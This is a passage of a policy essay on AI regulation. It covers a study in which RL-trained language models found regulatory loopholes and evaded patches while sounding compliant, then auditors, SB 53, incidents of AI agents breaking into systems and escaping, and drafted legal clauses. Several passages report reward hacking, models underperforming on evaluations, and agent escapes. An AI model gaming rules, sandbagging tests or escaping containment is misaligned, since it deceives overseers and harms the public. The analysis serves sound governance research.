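The firms in He's study choose from a fixed set of options, but real companies pay lawyers to think of new ones, and language models may take over some of that work. Liu, Mou and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Models Hack Rewards, and Society*, tested whether a model would find loopholes if it was rewarded only for doing well under a set of rules. They built SocioHack, a set of 72 simulated settings in areas such as finance, health care and immigration. For 32 of them, they reconstructed real rules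 as they stood before officials closed known loopholes. The other 40 contain loopholes the researchers planted, half in realistic institutions and half in invented worlds.

Training works like this:

1. The model reads the rule and a description of how the setting awards points, then writes a plan for scoring well. Nobody tells it to look for loopholes.
2. A second language model translates the plan into specific actions, works out the consequences from fixed instructions and gives the plan a score.
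3. Reinforcement learning makes the first model more likely to write plans like the ones that scored best.
4. The system turns each successful exploit into a patch, a sentence forbidding it, and later plans must respect every patch so far.

The trained model rediscovered 61.25 percent of the loopholes that officials had closed in the 32 historical settings. About 91 percent of the strategies it found in those settings matched one of those loopholes, so it wasn't just making many guesses.

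Training accounts for only part of the headline result. When Liu and colleagues drew the same number of plans from the untrained model, it recovered 53.75 percent of the historical loopholes. In the invented worlds, the untrained model did better than the trained one, finding 60.6 percent of the loopholes compared with 52.1 percent. Memorization may also explain some of the historical result, since the researchers collected those loopholes from news reports, forums and policy documents, and language models train on such texts. It is a less likely explanation in the invented worlds, where both versions of the model still found at least half of the loopholes.

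Liu and colleagues extended training from 10 rounds to 100 in five of the historical settings. The best scores came early, but the model kept finding new loopholes to the end, despite the patches. Many patches banned the form of a plan but left the weakness it exploited in place. Later plans followed the patch's wording and exploited the same weakness, often in language that sounded more compliant. Multiplying the penalties by as much as 20 delayed the first discovery, but the model still found most of the historical loopholes, probably because a plan that stays within the wording avoids many of the penalties.

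One setting, based on American drug-patent law, suggests how much faster this was than the real process. The model's first patches matched a change Congress made in 2003 and then a restriction the Supreme Court established in 2013. Its later patches resembled bills that Congress has not passed. Liu and colleagues caution that the order may not match history in other cases.

Both the simulator and the judge that decided whether a plan matched a historical loophole were versions of Google's Gemini 3 Flash. The judge agreed with the human verdict on 93 of 100 pairs, though two human annotators had agreed with each other on only 83. People also accepted about 90 percent of the simulator's readings of what a plan involved. These checks show that the judge can usually recognize when two texts describe the same weakness, but not that a plan would work, because no official, court or opposing lawyer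 ever challenged one. The judge also sometimes credited plans that only did what a patch required. Liu and colleagues present the results as evidence of a mechanism, not a measurement of real damage. They trained only fairly small open models, and four others they tried found between 46 and 52 percent of the historical loopholes.

The safeguards built into models offered little protection. Models often refused direct requests for weaknesses in a rule, but almost never refused when the task was to earn as many points as possible. When the trained model reviewed its own exploits, it flagged only 37 percent of them. A company that asks an AI system to minimize its regulatory costs may therefore get a loophole without asking for one, which makes it harder to tell what the company intended.

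### Whether AI helps rule-makers or companies more

Liu and colleagues point out that officials could run the same kind of search on a draft rule before it takes effect, with experts checking the results. This would help, but a company needs to find only one loophole that officials missed. Suppose a draft has ten loopholes, and a search has a 60 percent chance of finding each one. If officials search first and close six, a company that searches next has a 97 percent chance of finding at least one of the other four (1 − 0.4^4).

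That calculation assumes the two searches succeed or fail independently. If both sides use similar models, the company will tend to miss what the officials missed, and the early search will be worth much more. Frontier developers are a harder case because they can use their best models internally before any regulator has access to them.

Speed matters as well. Let *s* be the time a company takes to find a new gap after each amendment, and *a* the time officials then take to close it. Over many rounds:

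```
share of time a gap is open = a / (s + a)

company 3 months,  legislature 18 months:   18 / 21   = 86 percent
company 3 months,  agency 2 months:          2 / 5    = 40 percent
company 2 weeks,   agency 2 months:          2 / 2.5  = 80 percent
```

AI is unlikely to speed up companies and officials by the same factor, which would leave the share unchanged. A company can act as soon as it finds a gap, while officials need hearings, votes and notice periods that no model can shorten. A legislature can compensate by letting an agency amend the rules, as the Commerce Department does with its chip rules. But faster amendments are not enough if each one only moves the boundary, as ordinary updating did in He's simulation.

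AI could also make it cheaper to comply with rules. In *Automated Compliance and the Regulation of AI*, O'Keefe and Frazier (2026) expect AI systems to take over much of the work of safety testing, monitoring for incidents, writing transparency reports and keeping up with changes in the law. O'Keefe and Frazier generally disagree about how much to regulate AI, but both think cheaper compliance would make that choice less painful. Some burdens would remain, because AI agents can't physically guard a data center or shorten a mandatory six-month wait.

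O'Keefe and Frazier propose an "automatability trigger", under which a law takes effect only once AI can do most of the compliance work. In their example, a law on exporting dangerous models would wait until the commerce secretary found a tool that could tell which models it covers, with error rates of at most 1 percent and a price of at most $10,000 per model. This would protect small companies from expensive reviews by human experts. O'Keefe and Frazier acknowledge that the dangerous models could arrive before the tool does. The trigger also adds a new threshold, and companies that oppose the law would have an incentive to argue that no tool meets it.

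If an official test is cheap to run, a developer could also submit slightly different versions of a dangerous model until the tool wrongly cleared one, just as it could shop among evaluators. O'Keefe and Frazier would deny legal protection to a company that misled or manipulated its compliance software, and the regulator could enforce that by requiring the tool to log every run. They also imagine regulators' AI systems answering companies' questions almost instantly. This would help honest companies, but a company could also ask a thousand quick questions to find exactly where the limit is. A regulator that offers such a service should keep the questions and look for patterns in them.

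Automation would make both real testing and hollow paperwork easier. The paperwork may get easier sooner, because a language model can already write a plausible safety report, while making a model safe is still a research problem. AI probably helps rule-makers most before a rule takes effect and companies most afterward. Officials can reduce the companies' advantage if they have access to strong models and the power to amend the rule, but they still need reliable information about what companies are doing.

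### Auditors whom the company pays

That information usually comes from an auditor. The company being audited usually chooses and pays the auditor, so an auditor who reports bad news may lose the client.

Factories in the Indian state of Gujarat had to hire auditors to measure their pollution. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (2013), by Esther Duflo and colleagues, found that the auditors tended to report emissions just below the legal limit, though the true figure was often higher. The clustering was in the readings rather than in the factories' conduct, the distinction He draws. For a randomly chosen group of factories, the researchers assigned auditors at random, paid them from a central fund, had other people repeat some of the measurements, and later paid more for accurate work. Auditors in this group were 80 percent less likely to report falsely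 that a factory complied, and the factories cut their pollution.

In 2026 California became the third state, after Connecticut and Virginia, to enact a framework for independent AI verification, according to WilmerHale's *California Finalizes Next Wave of State AI and Privacy Regulation* (2026). One of its two new laws, SB 813, requires the state to certify, by January 2028, organizations that can test frontier models. Certification can keep out incompetent auditors, but the problem with the Gujarat auditors was mostly that the companies they audited had hired them. Certification would work better if the state also assigned the auditors, or at least had a second auditor repeat a sample of the tests.

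Repeating a test on an AI model takes more resources than measuring pollution with a meter. The Next Web's *California is deciding who may verify AI* (2026) reports that METR's investigation of the Hugging Face break-in used about $400,000 worth of access to AI models, which OpenAI supplied free. The investigators relied on a model from the same family as those that took part in the attack. METR's findings may still be right, and they included evidence that embarrassed OpenAI. But an auditor that can't afford its own tools depends on the goodwill of the company it is auditing. A public fund, financed by a fee on all large developers, would remove that dependence at little cost to them.

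### Employees who report problems

An auditor sees mostly what the company chooses to show, so an employee may be the only person who can reveal the rest. SB 53 protects employees from retaliation only if they work on critical safety risks. *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections* (Winshell, 2025) reports that late amendments narrowed eligibility and weakened safeguards that critics had wanted. An engineer on another team who notices something alarming may have to rely on California's general whistleblower law.

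Small fines also limit what a state can offer such people. The US Securities and Exchange Commission pays whistleblowers 10 to 30 percent of the money it collects in cases where sanctions exceed $1 million. A single SB 53 violation could never qualify. Even if California used the same percentages without the minimum, an employee would risk a career in a well-paid industry for at most $300,000. Thirty percent of the European maximum in the earlier example would be $180 million. That is more than anyone needs, but it shows that larger fines can make detection more likely by funding larger rewards.

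### Private regulators with a government license

*Regulatory Markets* (Hadfield and Clark, 2023) proposes handing the checking to licensed private regulators. Each developer would have to hire one but could choose which. The regulators would compete to find cheaper and better ways of supervising, and the government would monitor their results and revoke the license of any that failed. Clark co-founded Anthropic, which would be one of the regulators' customers.

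Private regulators could pay enough to hire experts and could change their methods in weeks, which would shorten *a* in the formula above without a vote in the legislature. But developers may choose the most lenient regulator. Credit rating agencies had a similar role before the 2008 financial crisis. The US government recognized a few agencies, and the banks that issued securities chose and paid the ones that rated those securities. According to the official inquiry into the crisis, 83 percent of the mortgage securities that Moody's gave its top rating in 2006 were later downgraded.

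Hadfield and Clark rely on the threat of losing the license to prevent this. That can work where the government sees results often enough to tell a strict regulator from a lax one. If the goal is to avoid a catastrophe, both will have perfect records until one happens. The government would then have to inspect how the private regulators work, which requires much of the expertise it had hoped to get from them. Assigning developers to regulators, instead of letting them choose, would remove the worst incentive but also most of the competition.

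### Verifying what companies report under SB 53

*Trust but Verify*, the Carnegie Endowment report by Singer, Ziosi and colleagues, takes a more modest view of SB 53's purpose. Policymakers may lock in bad rules if they act early, or leave people exposed to serious risks if they wait. The law is meant to ease this choice by producing evidence that government bodies can check and lawmakers can use when writing later laws. On this view, the first version of a rule doesn't have to withstand every company that games it, as long as officials learn enough to write a better second version.

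That only works if the evidence is good. The Carnegie report says California still has to strengthen its arrangements for evaluating models and make sure the government receives enough information about serious incidents. It also identifies choices the state has yet to get right in carrying out SB 53, such as how detailed a framework must be and how to sort incident reports by urgency. A vague framework and a one-paragraph incident report would satisfy much of the law today while giving the next legislature almost no useful evidence.

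The pool of possible checkers is small, as the list of contributors shows. Since finishing their work on the report, one contributor has joined Anthropic, another has joined OpenAI, and a third has joined California's emergency office, which receives the incident reports.

### OpenAI's request to strengthen SB 53

On August 21, 2026, OpenAI asked California to amend SB 53, a month after identifying itself as the source of the Hugging Face break-in. The company had not supported the bill before the governor signed it. The Next Web's *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought* calls OpenAI the first major AI company to seek changes to the law. OpenAI wanted the law to cover models during training and evaluation, require developers to monitor them for serious incidents, and strengthen cybersecurity requirements throughout development.

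The proposal would have closed the gap that the July break-in exposed, but OpenAI defined the new trigger narrowly. It covered conduct that "could bypass a third party's security controls" and compromise that party's confidential information. This closely matches what happened to Hugging Face, but it fits the German wiki that OpenAI's agents took over in May less well, because they stole nothing there and a company could argue that no confidential information was ever at risk. A patch written around the last incident has the same weakness that Liu and colleagues saw in their simulated patches.

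Critics mostly questioned OpenAI's motives. Darren Kimura, who runs a company that sells AI control systems, told Fortune that the new duties could become a "moat" protecting established developers, because smaller competitors would find them harder to afford. He also accepted that the protections might be needed anyway. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026), in *OpenAI asks for more regulation from California*, notes that OpenAI had made a similar argument about costs a year earlier, when it wanted fewer state rules: "Large firms can absorb those costs; early-stage teams often cannot." The objection is weaker as long as SB 53's main duties apply only to developers with more than $500 million in revenue, which leaves out most start-ups.

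Nathan Calvin of Encode found OpenAI's account of its past support for SB 53 "a little funny", but he welcomed the request because many policymakers had not yet grasped that a model can be dangerous before its release. Pranav Dixit, a Business Insider journalist, offered a more cynical reading, that OpenAI gets to advertise how powerful its unreleased models are and then take credit for slowing them down. OpenAI's motives don't determine whether the amendment was a good idea, but legislators should read the definitions carefully when a company has self-interested reasons for proposing a rule.

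The request came ten days before the legislative session ended on August 31 and appears not to have become law. A spokesperson for Governor Newsom told Mission Local that SB 53 "was designed to be updated based on evolving threats and needs". Kuang (2026) reported in *Newsom orders new AI safety rules for state agencies* that in September Newsom ordered state agencies to draft new safety rules and revived parts of the bill he had vetoed in 2024, including a "kill switch".

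The resulting recommendations, published on November 18, went well beyond what OpenAI had asked for. According to Newsroom America's *Newsom Unveils Plan for Emergency AI Shutdown Powers and Mandatory Safety Standards* (2026), the state would set baseline standards instead of leaving them to companies. It would require independent testing throughout training and deployment, expand incident reporting, and gain the power to shut down a dangerous model in an emergency. It could also limit the use of AI to design its successors. Newsom leaves office in January, but Newsroom America's *Newsom's AI Safety Recommendations Draw Backing as Becerra Pledges January Action* (2026) reports that his successor, Xavier Becerra, has promised to move quickly on legislation.

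California lawmakers introduced a package of bills on December 7 covering safety standards, stronger human oversight, emergency shutdown plans and a moratorium on self-improving AI, according to KTVU's *California senators introduce 'landmark' AI bills* (2026). A California law passed in 2027 normally takes effect on January 1, 2028, unless two-thirds of each house votes to treat the bill as urgent. That date is almost 18 months after the break-in that showed the gap.

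## One safety aim drafted as four kinds of rule

In September 2026, ARI (2026) and other advocacy groups wrote to the Senate asking for more examination of AI models before deployment, "both internally and externally". Suppose a legislature agreed, and wanted to stop companies from using a model, or letting anyone else use it, until they had tested and contained its capacity for cyberattack. It could write this aim as any of the four main kinds of rule. No legislature has proposed the illustrative drafts below, but each borrows from a real law, code or bill.

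Suppose also that a developer has trained a model that hacks well. It wants its engineers and customers to start using the model at once and would rather skip the tests. Its lawyers can try five moves:

1. Stay under the number that decides whether the rule applies or whether the model passes.
2. Rename the activity, for example by calling ordinary use "evaluation".
3. Split the work among several entities so that none of them is covered.
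4. Delay the step that triggers the duty.
5. Tune the model, or the way the company tests it, to the official test.

### The four drafts

A prescriptive rule can take its definitions from California's SB 53:

> A large frontier developer shall not deploy a frontier model, or use one extensively inside the company, until it has run the cyberattack evaluations in Schedule 1 and installed the network controls in Schedule 2. "Frontier model" means a foundation model trained with more than 10^26 operations. "Deploy" means to give a third party access to the model, except for the purpose of developing or evaluating it.

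A developer can stay under this number by ending training at 9.9 × 10^25 operations, however well the model hacks by then. It could also use the exception at the end by signing up 200 business customers as "evaluation partners". AGORA's text of the real law, *California Senate Bill 53* (2025), has a similar exception for access whose "primary purpose" is developing or evaluating the model. Use inside the company could also grow week by week without anyone deciding that it had become extensive.

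Splitting the work might succeed too. SB 53 adds together the revenue of affiliated companies, but it defines a frontier developer by how much computing power "the person" used. If one subsidiary trains a model with 9 × 10^25 operations and another adds 2 × 10^25, the finished model is over the threshold, because the law counts the original training run toward the total. But each subsidiary could argue that it did not use enough computing power itself to be a frontier developer. Tuning is hardly necessary, since the draft sets no pass mark. The developer can run the evaluations with poor prompts and few tools, then record the low scores.

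For an outcome standard, a drafter could look to the EU's Code of Practice. Samwald, Bengio and colleagues (2025), in *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models*, ask companies to define measurable tiers of risk based on what a model can do. A legislature could turn one such tier into a legal limit:

> No one may use a general-purpose AI model unless, with its safeguards running, the model completes fewer than 2 percent of the tasks in the National Cyberattack Test. The developer may choose how to achieve this result.

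Splitting and delay don't get around this rule, because the limit applies to whoever uses the model and from the first use. But a model that completes 1.9 percent of the tasks passes, and an attacker can try more than once. If each attempt has an independent 1.9 percent chance of success, the chance of at least one success in 100 attempts is 85 percent (1 − 0.981^100).

The developer can also rename the product, since a "specialized coding model" may not count as general-purpose. xAI similarly exempted its coding model from its own honesty threshold. Another option is to tune the model to fail tasks that resemble the test. This can happen even without a dishonest engineer, because a model can detect an evaluation and underperform on its own, which the Code counts as deception.

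The burden-of-proof rule drafted below draws on federal bills. It requires approval before release, as in the MONITOR Act, and testing before internal use, as in the SAFE AI Act. Its spending test and definition of "affiliate" are based on the July version of the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), which Representative Lori Trahan has since revised. The "Office" is a hypothetical regulator.

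> A large developer shall not release a model or put it into internal use until the Office accepts the developer's proof that it has contained the model's capacity for cyberattack. "Large developer" means an entity that, with its affiliates, spent at least $1 billion on AI development in the past 36 months. "Affiliate" means an entity that controls, or is controlled by, another entity through an intermediary.

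Delay fails because a company that applies later only gets permission later. A leading developer can't stay under the spending threshold without falling behind, although an efficient newcomer might. Tuning partly works because, although the Office can ask for further tests, a company that applies every few months will learn which ones the Office prefers. Renaming succeeds if the company can call internal use "training". For example, when a new model writes code for its successor, the company can say the work is part of training the successor.

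Splitting succeeds because the draft copies a flawed definition of "affiliate" from the July bill. Read literally, the definition covers only control through an intermediary. If a parent company spends $600 million and a laboratory it owns outright spends another $600 million, the two amounts aren't added together, because the parent controls the laboratory directly. SB 53 avoids the problem by covering control "directly or indirectly". A court might correct the mistake, but until then the developer could rely on the literal wording.

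A broad principle can be written in one sentence. California's vetoed SB 1047 included a duty of reasonable care, and *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) reports that Senate negotiators also wanted a duty of care for AI companies.

> A developer shall take reasonable care to ensure that nobody uses a model under its control, inside or outside the company, until the developer has tested and contained the model's ability to carry out cyberattacks.

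This draft has no number to stay under, and a judge can look past the name a company gives to an activity. The other three moves partly work. A developer can transfer the model to a partner it doesn't control. It can also delay testing and argue that waiting was reasonable because good tests didn't exist. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026), which comments on a proposed federal framework, gives this argument some support. It lists evaluation methods and certified assessors among the things the framework relied on that did not yet exist. And if a developer's competitors all use the same weak test, a developer that passes it will appear to have taken reasonable care.

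The choice of standard also matters. The July FRONTIER Act treats risk mitigation as acceptable if a model's anticipated benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk. Under that standard, a developer could justify a 1 percent chance of a $100 billion disaster by forecasting more than $1 billion in benefits.

| Move | Prescriptive rule | Outcome standard | Burden of proof | Principle |
|---|---|---|---|---|
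| Stay under the number | Succeeds | Succeeds | Fails for a leading developer | Fails |
| Rename the activity | Succeeds | Succeeds | Succeeds | Fails |
| Split it among entities | Might succeed | Fails | Succeeds on a literal reading | Works in part |
| Delay the triggering step | Succeeds | Fails | Fails | Works in part |
| Tune to the test | Succeeds | Succeeds | Works in part | Works in part |

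The principle does best in the table, but the table doesn't account for enforcement. A move "fails" if a judge would probably reject it, and under the principle no judge will consider it until somebody has discovered the conduct and sued, perhaps after an attack. The prescriptive rule does worst, but it is the easiest to enforce against a developer that ignores it, because an inspector could find out in an afternoon whether the company had run the Schedule 1 evaluations.

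### One repair for each draft

In the prescriptive rule, the drafter could replace "deploy" and "use extensively" with a broader term:

> "Use" means any operation of the model except training it or running the Schedule 1 evaluations. It includes trials by customers, work on the company's own software and the supervision of other models.

This list is non-exhaustive, meaning that its examples don't limit the definition. Courts sometimes treat a list as complete, reasoning that a drafter who named three things left out a fourth on purpose. To prevent this, the EU's Code defines "including" as introducing a minimum set that points to further items. With this change, "evaluation partners" count as users, and the duty begins with the first real use.

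This rule delays honest developers. An engineer who wants to spend five minutes checking whether a new version can fix a bug must first wait for the full evaluations. If the evaluations take four days and the company produces a version every week, its staff can use each version for only three days before the next one arrives.

Broad lists can also catch things nobody meant to ban. *The Governance Misspecification Problem* gives the example of a 1998 copyright law aimed at "black boxes", physical devices for decrypting pirated material. Congress banned any "technology, product, service, device, component, or part thereof" designed for that purpose. Pirates used free software instead. Courts applied the ban to the software and even to links to websites that offered it, which raised free-speech problems Congress had not foreseen.

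The outcome standard needs a stricter test that somebody keeps up to date:

> The Office shall give the model 100 attempts at each task, with the best tools and prompts available, and shall count the task as completed if any attempt succeeds. It shall replace the tasks by June 30 each year. No developer may rely on a set of tasks that the Office has failed to replace on time.

A model with a 1.9 percent chance on each attempt would now complete about 85 percent of the tasks and fail the standard. To pass, it would need a chance of about 0.02 percent per attempt, a hundredth of the original limit. Testing would cost roughly a hundred times as much, rising from $10,000 to $1 million for 500 tasks at $20 per attempt. More seriously, the standard would keep good models from defenders, because finding a flaw in one's own software takes much the same skill as finding one in somebody else's.

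The second sentence delegates power to amend the test and sets a deadline for using it. Arnold and Llerena recommend a narrow power of this kind for incident reports and for reporting on unreleased models, because they expect the right scope to change as governments learn more. The July FRONTIER Act lets the regulator raise the compute and spending thresholds but never lower them, and a change takes effect no sooner than 180 days after publication. These limits protect companies from a regulator that wants to cover more and more of them, but they don't help if more efficient training makes models below the thresholds dangerous.

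The last sentence of the repair is what American lawyers call a hammer, a consequence that follows automatically if an agency misses its deadline. In 1984 Congress gave the Environmental Protection Agency a series of deadlines for setting treatment standards for hazardous waste. If the agency missed one, companies could no longer dispose of the affected waste on land. The agency finished the last main set of standards in May 1990, the month it was due. A hammer gives companies a reason to want the regulator to finish, but if the regulator is late anyway, honest developers suffer.

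In the burden-of-proof rule, the drafter can correct the definition of "affiliate" and make the developer justify any exemption:

> A developer's spending includes spending by every entity it controls, directly or indirectly, and by every partner that helps it build the model. A developer that claims to be training a model rather than using it shall prove the claim.

It makes sense to require a developer that claims an exemption to prove that it applies, because the developer has the records of what its staff and models did. SB 53 already shifts the burden of proof in retaliation cases. For example, once an employee has shown that retaliation for reporting a risk probably contributed to a dismissal, the developer has to prove by "clear and convincing evidence" that it would have dismissed the employee anyway. This is a stricter standard than the employee has to meet. Signatories to the EU's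 Code similarly accept that they will often need safety methods that are at least state of the art, unless a less advanced method can conclusively rule out the risk.

Honest developers would have to keep detailed logs and wait for approvals. If the Office takes 60 days to review a version and a developer produces 12 versions a year, about two will be waiting at any time (12 × 60 / 365). The partnership clause could also cover a university group that helps a large developer with one model, even if the group's own budget is tiny.

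The principle needs something that an inspector can check before an accident:

> Before the first use of a model, the developer shall record why it considers the testing and containment adequate, and shall review that record every six months. Following common practice does not by itself prove reasonable care.

A developer that postponed testing would have no adequate record to show, and the review date would make it reconsider even if nothing had gone wrong. The last sentence addresses a weak test that every developer uses. American courts have long accepted that a common practice can still be inadequate. In a 1932 case about two tugboats that lost their barges in a storm, a federal appeals court held the tugs' owners responsible for failing to provide working radios that could have picked up the weather forecast, even though most owners didn't provide them.

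The burden here falls on candid employees. If an engineer writes that the team is "80 percent confident" in the containment, that sentence may later be quoted in a lawsuit. Company lawyers will advise staff to write less, and inspectors will then learn less from the record. A legislature could reduce this problem by barring the use of honest statements of doubt as proof of negligence, though this would also protect careless companies.

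### Purpose clauses in court

*The Governance Misspecification Problem*, from the Institute for Law and AI, recommends that lawmakers avoid proxies where possible and otherwise say openly that a number is a proxy, so that officials don't start treating the number as the goal. It also advises lawmakers to state the rule's purpose in the text, review regularly whether the rule is achieving it, and let agencies amend the rule quickly. An American agency can, for example, issue an "interim final rule" that takes effect at once and collect public comments afterward. The article warns that agencies often treat reviews as paperwork.

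A purpose clause states the rule's purpose in the text itself and can tell courts to interpret everything else accordingly. For the cyberattack rule, it might read:

> Courts and officials shall interpret this section so that nobody uses a model before its developer has tested and contained the model's capacity for cyberattack.

This clause would help the state argue that "evaluation partners" are really customers, or that a directly owned laboratory is an affiliate. It would help much less with a numerical threshold, because a judge can read a vague word broadly but can't easily read "more than 10^26" to include 9.9 × 10^25.

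The evidence on purpose clauses is thin, but according to the article, they have played a key role in the reasoning of several important court decisions. In the Rio case, judges followed the text of the home-recording law at the expense of its purpose. The case isn't a clear test of purpose clauses, because the article takes the law's purpose from a Senate report, not from the statute.

The 1999 Supreme Court case Sutton v. United Air Lines shows that a statement of purpose can affect how a court rules, though perhaps not in the way its drafters hoped. The Americans with Disabilities Act of 1990 opened with a section of findings and purposes, which said that some 43 million Americans had disabilities. Twin sisters with severe nearsightedness sued United after it rejected them as pilots because of their eyesight without glasses. They saw normally with glasses, so the court had to decide whether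 people count as disabled under the Act if glasses or medicine correct their condition.

Seven of the nine justices said no. They relied partly on the Act's definition of disability, but called the opening findings critical and said these required their conclusion. They reasoned that Congress would have given a number much higher than 43 million if it had meant to include everyone with a correctable condition. The Act was meant to protect people from discrimination, and a figure in its opening section helped to narrow that protection. In 2008 Congress amended the Act to reject the court's approach and removed the figure. One case can't show how such clauses usually work, but it is a good reason to keep numbers out of them.

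A purpose clause is also more useful when it states only one purpose. SB 53's instruction to construe it liberally is less useful because its findings contain several. They include warnings of catastrophe, but also the aims of balancing risks against benefits and "avoiding burdening smaller companies behind the frontier". A developer just below the threshold could quote the last aim in its defense. Legislators often include competing aims to win colleagues' votes, so a clause with a single purpose may be harder to pass.

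### A combined clause

The repaired drafts have different strengths, and a legislature can combine them. The version below uses a simple number to determine who is covered, addresses avoidance through a broad duty, and puts the burden of proof on the developer.

> **(1) Purpose.** Courts and officials shall interpret this section so that nobody uses a model before its developer has tested and contained the model's capacity for cyberattack. The threshold in (2) serves only to identify developers whose models could do serious harm. **(2) Coverage.** This section covers a developer that has spent at least $1 billion on AI development in the past 36 months. The total includes spending by every entity that it controls or that controls it, directly or indirectly, and by partners that help build its models. **(3) Proof before use.** A covered developer shall not use a model, or let anyone else use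 it, until the Office accepts proof that the developer has tested and contained the model's capacity for cyberattack. "Use" means any operation of the model, including training and evaluation, outside an environment that the developer has proved to be isolated. **(4) Avoidance.** No developer shall arrange its spending, contracts, timing or descriptions in a way that defeats the purpose in (1), whatever its motive. The Office may disregard such an arrangement, and may fine a developer that continues it after notice. A developer that claims to fall outside this section shall prove it. **(5) Amendment.** By June 30 each year, the Office shall replace its tests and shall raise, lower or confirm the threshold in (2). No developer may rely on tests that the Office has failed to replace on time.

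Most companies can tell from their accounts that the clause doesn't apply to them, and a start-up can use its accounts to prove it. A developer can't avoid the clause by splitting the work, because the threshold counts the spending of affiliates and partners. Renaming the activity doesn't help, because "use" is defined by where the model runs. Delay doesn't help either, because nobody may use the model outside isolation until the Office accepts the proof. The developer can keep, train and test a model in isolation for as long as it likes, but it must first prove that the isolation works. OpenAI's two escapes show why the draft requires this proof.

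Staying under the threshold is harder to prevent. Suppose an efficient developer spends $900 million and builds a model that hacks as well as its larger competitors' models. The Office can lower the threshold at the next review. It can also act sooner under (4), which would then work as a power to designate dangerous developers. The fines start only after notice because a company in this position may honestly have thought it was exempt.

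The legislature would have to bring the clause into force in stages. If (3) took effect before the Office had any tests, nobody could get approval and the clause would ban every new model. The Institute for Security and Technology similarly worries that Congress might override state laws before the new federal system is ready to replace them. The SAFE AI Act would delay most of its measures, but according to Hashim and colleagues, the commerce secretary could issue emergency halting orders almost immediately. The combined clause could similarly require isolation first, because engineers can already test isolation, and add the approval requirement once the Office has tests it trusts.

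A developer can still satisfy (4) with a model tuned to the test. The developer's proof consists largely of test results, and although (4) forbids deliberately distorting them, a model can underperform on tests without anyone intending it. The developer would then submit accurate scores for a model that is better at hacking in use than it was in the test.

The EU's Code asks companies to allow a safety margin for this kind of error. For example, if the limit is 2 percent of tasks, the Office could accept only models that complete fewer than 0.5 percent. This would catch a model that could complete 4 percent but hid half of its ability, because it would score 2 percent. If it hid nine-tenths, it would score 0.4 percent and pass.
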